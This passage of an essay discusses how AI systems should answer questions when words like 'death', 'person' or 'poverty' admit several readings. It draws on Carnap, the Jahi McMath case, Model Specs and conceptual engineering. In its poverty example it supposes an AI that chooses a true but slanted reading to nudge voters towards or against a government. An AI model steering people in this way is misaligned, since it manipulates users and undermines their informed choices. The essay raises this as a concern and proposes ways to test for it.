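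The October 2026 revision does not seem to have changed OpenAI's approach much. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty now includes being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about. Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. The flat-Earth and tarot examples are also easy, because human experts already know what is wrong with the assumptions behind them. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, points out that the rules describe intended behaviour, and that OpenAI says its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

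### When the asker can't follow the better concept

A modern chemist could teach someone from 1780 about oxygen in an afternoon, but an AI's concepts might take humans years to learn, or be impossible for them to understand. In *The Legibility Problem*, Carter expects AI systems to make scientific discoveries using concepts that don't map onto ours, and compares these systems to chess programs. Players trust the best chess programs without fully understanding their moves, because the programs play better than any human.

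Carter argues that people can't use discoveries they can't interpret, and calls for a "translation layer" between human science and AI science. But one of Carter's own examples suggests that people can use a discovery with very little interpretation. Millions of people take the diabetes drug metformin, although nobody fully understands how it works. A patient who asks whether to take it needs to know its benefits and risks, which a doctor can explain in ordinary words. People learned about those through clinical trials, and they could also use trials to test a drug that an AI discovered.

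It is harder to answer someone who asks why such a drug works. An AI whose explanation had no human counterpart could say:

"The drug lowers blood sugar, mainly by making your liver release less of it. This simplified account correctly predicts what happens if you miss a meal, but it doesn't explain why the drug works better for some people than for others. I can't yet explain that in terms you know, but I can predict who will benefit, and you can check my predictions in a trial."

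This answer includes the range within which the simple account works, as a good answer about caloric does, and a warning that something is missing, so the asker won't mistake the simplification for the whole explanation. A successful trial would support the predictions but not show that the hidden explanation was true. Carnot, for example, was right about the limit on steam engines' efficiency even though he wrongly believed that heat is conserved.

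Teaching may also be more practical than it sounds. In a study published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, for concepts that human players don't seem to use. They showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, along with the program's moves. All four then did better on new positions of the same kind. They learned from examples rather than definitions, much as Kuhn thought students learn "mass". But the study had only four participants, all among the best players in the world, and chess has a program that can check every answer.

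### Words that carry law and values

In the cases so far, choosing what should replace a word depends mostly on better knowledge of the world. Such knowledge helps less with words such as "death" and "person". Laws and moral rules depend on these words, so choosing what should replace them is partly a decision about how to treat people.

Rudolf Carnap described this kind of replacement in 1950 and called it *explication*. We replace a vague everyday concept with a more exact one. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful for stating general laws, and as simple as the other aims allow. In his example, zoologists replaced an everyday concept of fish that included whales with one that left them out. Carnap thought it made no good sense to ask whether an explication was right or wrong, only whether it was satisfactory.

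Strawson objected in 1963 that Carnap's method of explication can change the subject. Someone who wishes they understood the human heart does not want a physiology textbook. Explication works best when everyone wants to use the concept for the same purpose, as zoologists did with "fish". But people use the concept of death for several purposes. Doctors use it to decide when they may remove organs, courts to decide when an heir inherits, and families to decide when to mourn.

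In December 2013, doctors in California declared thirteen-year-old Jahi McMath brain-dead after throat surgery. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where doctors may not use brain tests to declare someone dead if that would violate the person's religious beliefs. A ventilator kept her breathing there until June 2018. Her California death certificate dates her death to 2013 and her New Jersey certificate to 2018.

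An AI with a perfect model of her body could have described which functions had stopped and whether any could return. Some of that would have mattered a great deal, since people disputed whether her brain had lost all function. But it would not have settled whether a body with a beating heart and no working brain is a dead person. If a son asks whether his father is dead, a good answer would be:

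"His brain has stopped working and will not recover. His heart is beating because a machine is breathing for him. Doctors and the law here count this as death. Some families don't, often for religious reasons, and the hospital can explain what choices you have."

This tells him everything the AI knows that bears on his question, and gives the legal answer without presenting it as a discovery.

"Person" raises the same difficulty. In 2022, New York's highest court ruled five to two that an elephant called Happy was not a person who could challenge her confinement in a zoo. The majority accepted that elephants are intelligent. More facts about elephants might have changed some judges' minds, but the judges mainly disagreed about who should have a legal right to freedom.

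Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in his article "Rescuing the utility function" that learning what things are made of should not, by default, change what we value. (A *utility function* assigns a number to each possible outcome to represent how much someone wants it.) If we care about living people and then find that life involves no vital spirit, we should go on caring about the same people. He presents this as a rule about what we ought to do, not as a description of how minds work.

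The principle is a good defence against an AI that discovers there are "really" only atoms and concludes that nobody matters. It helps less when two new concepts replace one old one. McMath's family and her doctors could both say that they still valued life, but they disagreed about whether the part worth preserving was the working body or the capacity for a mind.

Philosophers who work on *conceptual engineering*, the study of how to improve our concepts, disagree about how much control people have over what words mean. Sally Haslanger argued in 2000 that we should define concepts such as race and gender according to what we want them to do for us. Herman Cappelen replied in 2018 that meanings depend on so many outside factors that nobody can reliably control them. That seems right about a philosopher who proposes a new definition, but it is less true of legislators, who can define "death"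 for the purposes of a law. It might not be true of an AI that answers questions for a billion people. If such a system always called brain-dead patients alive, ordinary usage might change without anyone voting for it.

Anthropic's constitution avoids one form of this problem by using ethical words such as "good" to mean whatever they normally mean in context. That is a sensible default, but it doesn't settle what a model should say when normal usage differs, as it did between California and New Jersey.

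### Who chooses the reading?

An answerer that can choose between true readings can push people towards a conclusion without saying anything false. Suppose a voter asks an AI whether a household has escaped poverty. The household's income has risen from £12,100 to £12,600 a year, while the national median has risen from £20,000 to £22,000.

| Definition of poverty | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
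| Income below a fixed line of £12,500 | Poor | Not poor |
| Income below 60 per cent of the median | Not poor (line at £12,000) | Poor (line at £13,200) |

An AI that favoured the government could say that the household has escaped poverty, and one that opposed it could say that the household has fallen into poverty. Both could defend their answers as correct. The voter would be unlikely to notice, and a system that made the same choice for millions of voters could affect an election.

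The October 2026 Model Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns that a model undermines human agency when it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". An answerer that privately decides what someone's word really refers to does something similar. Anthropic has a related concern, that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society.

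The simplest protection is for the answerer to state which reading it is using and mention any other that would change the asker's decision. The voter should hear that the household has risen above the fixed line and fallen below the relative one. The answerer still has influence, because it decides which alternatives to mention and in what order. With a superhuman system, people might not know that a third reading existed.

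People could test for this kind of steering by having a supporter and an opponent of the government ask the same question. OpenAI's 2025 document says that the facts in a reply to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases it. That rule needs an exception for purpose. The answerer may choose a reading based on what the asker will do with the answer, though not on which answer the asker hopes to hear. For example, a physicist who wants to control a particle's path should get a different figure from one who wants to identify the particle.

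When many people have to rely on the same word, it is better for them to agree on its interpretation than for an AI to choose one for each of them. The parties to CITES already do this when they adopt a standard list of species names. An AI could help by calculating how many giraffes would lose protection under each list and pointing out any classification the parties had missed. When someone asks whether a particular giraffe is protected, the AI should then use the list the parties chose and say that it is doing so.
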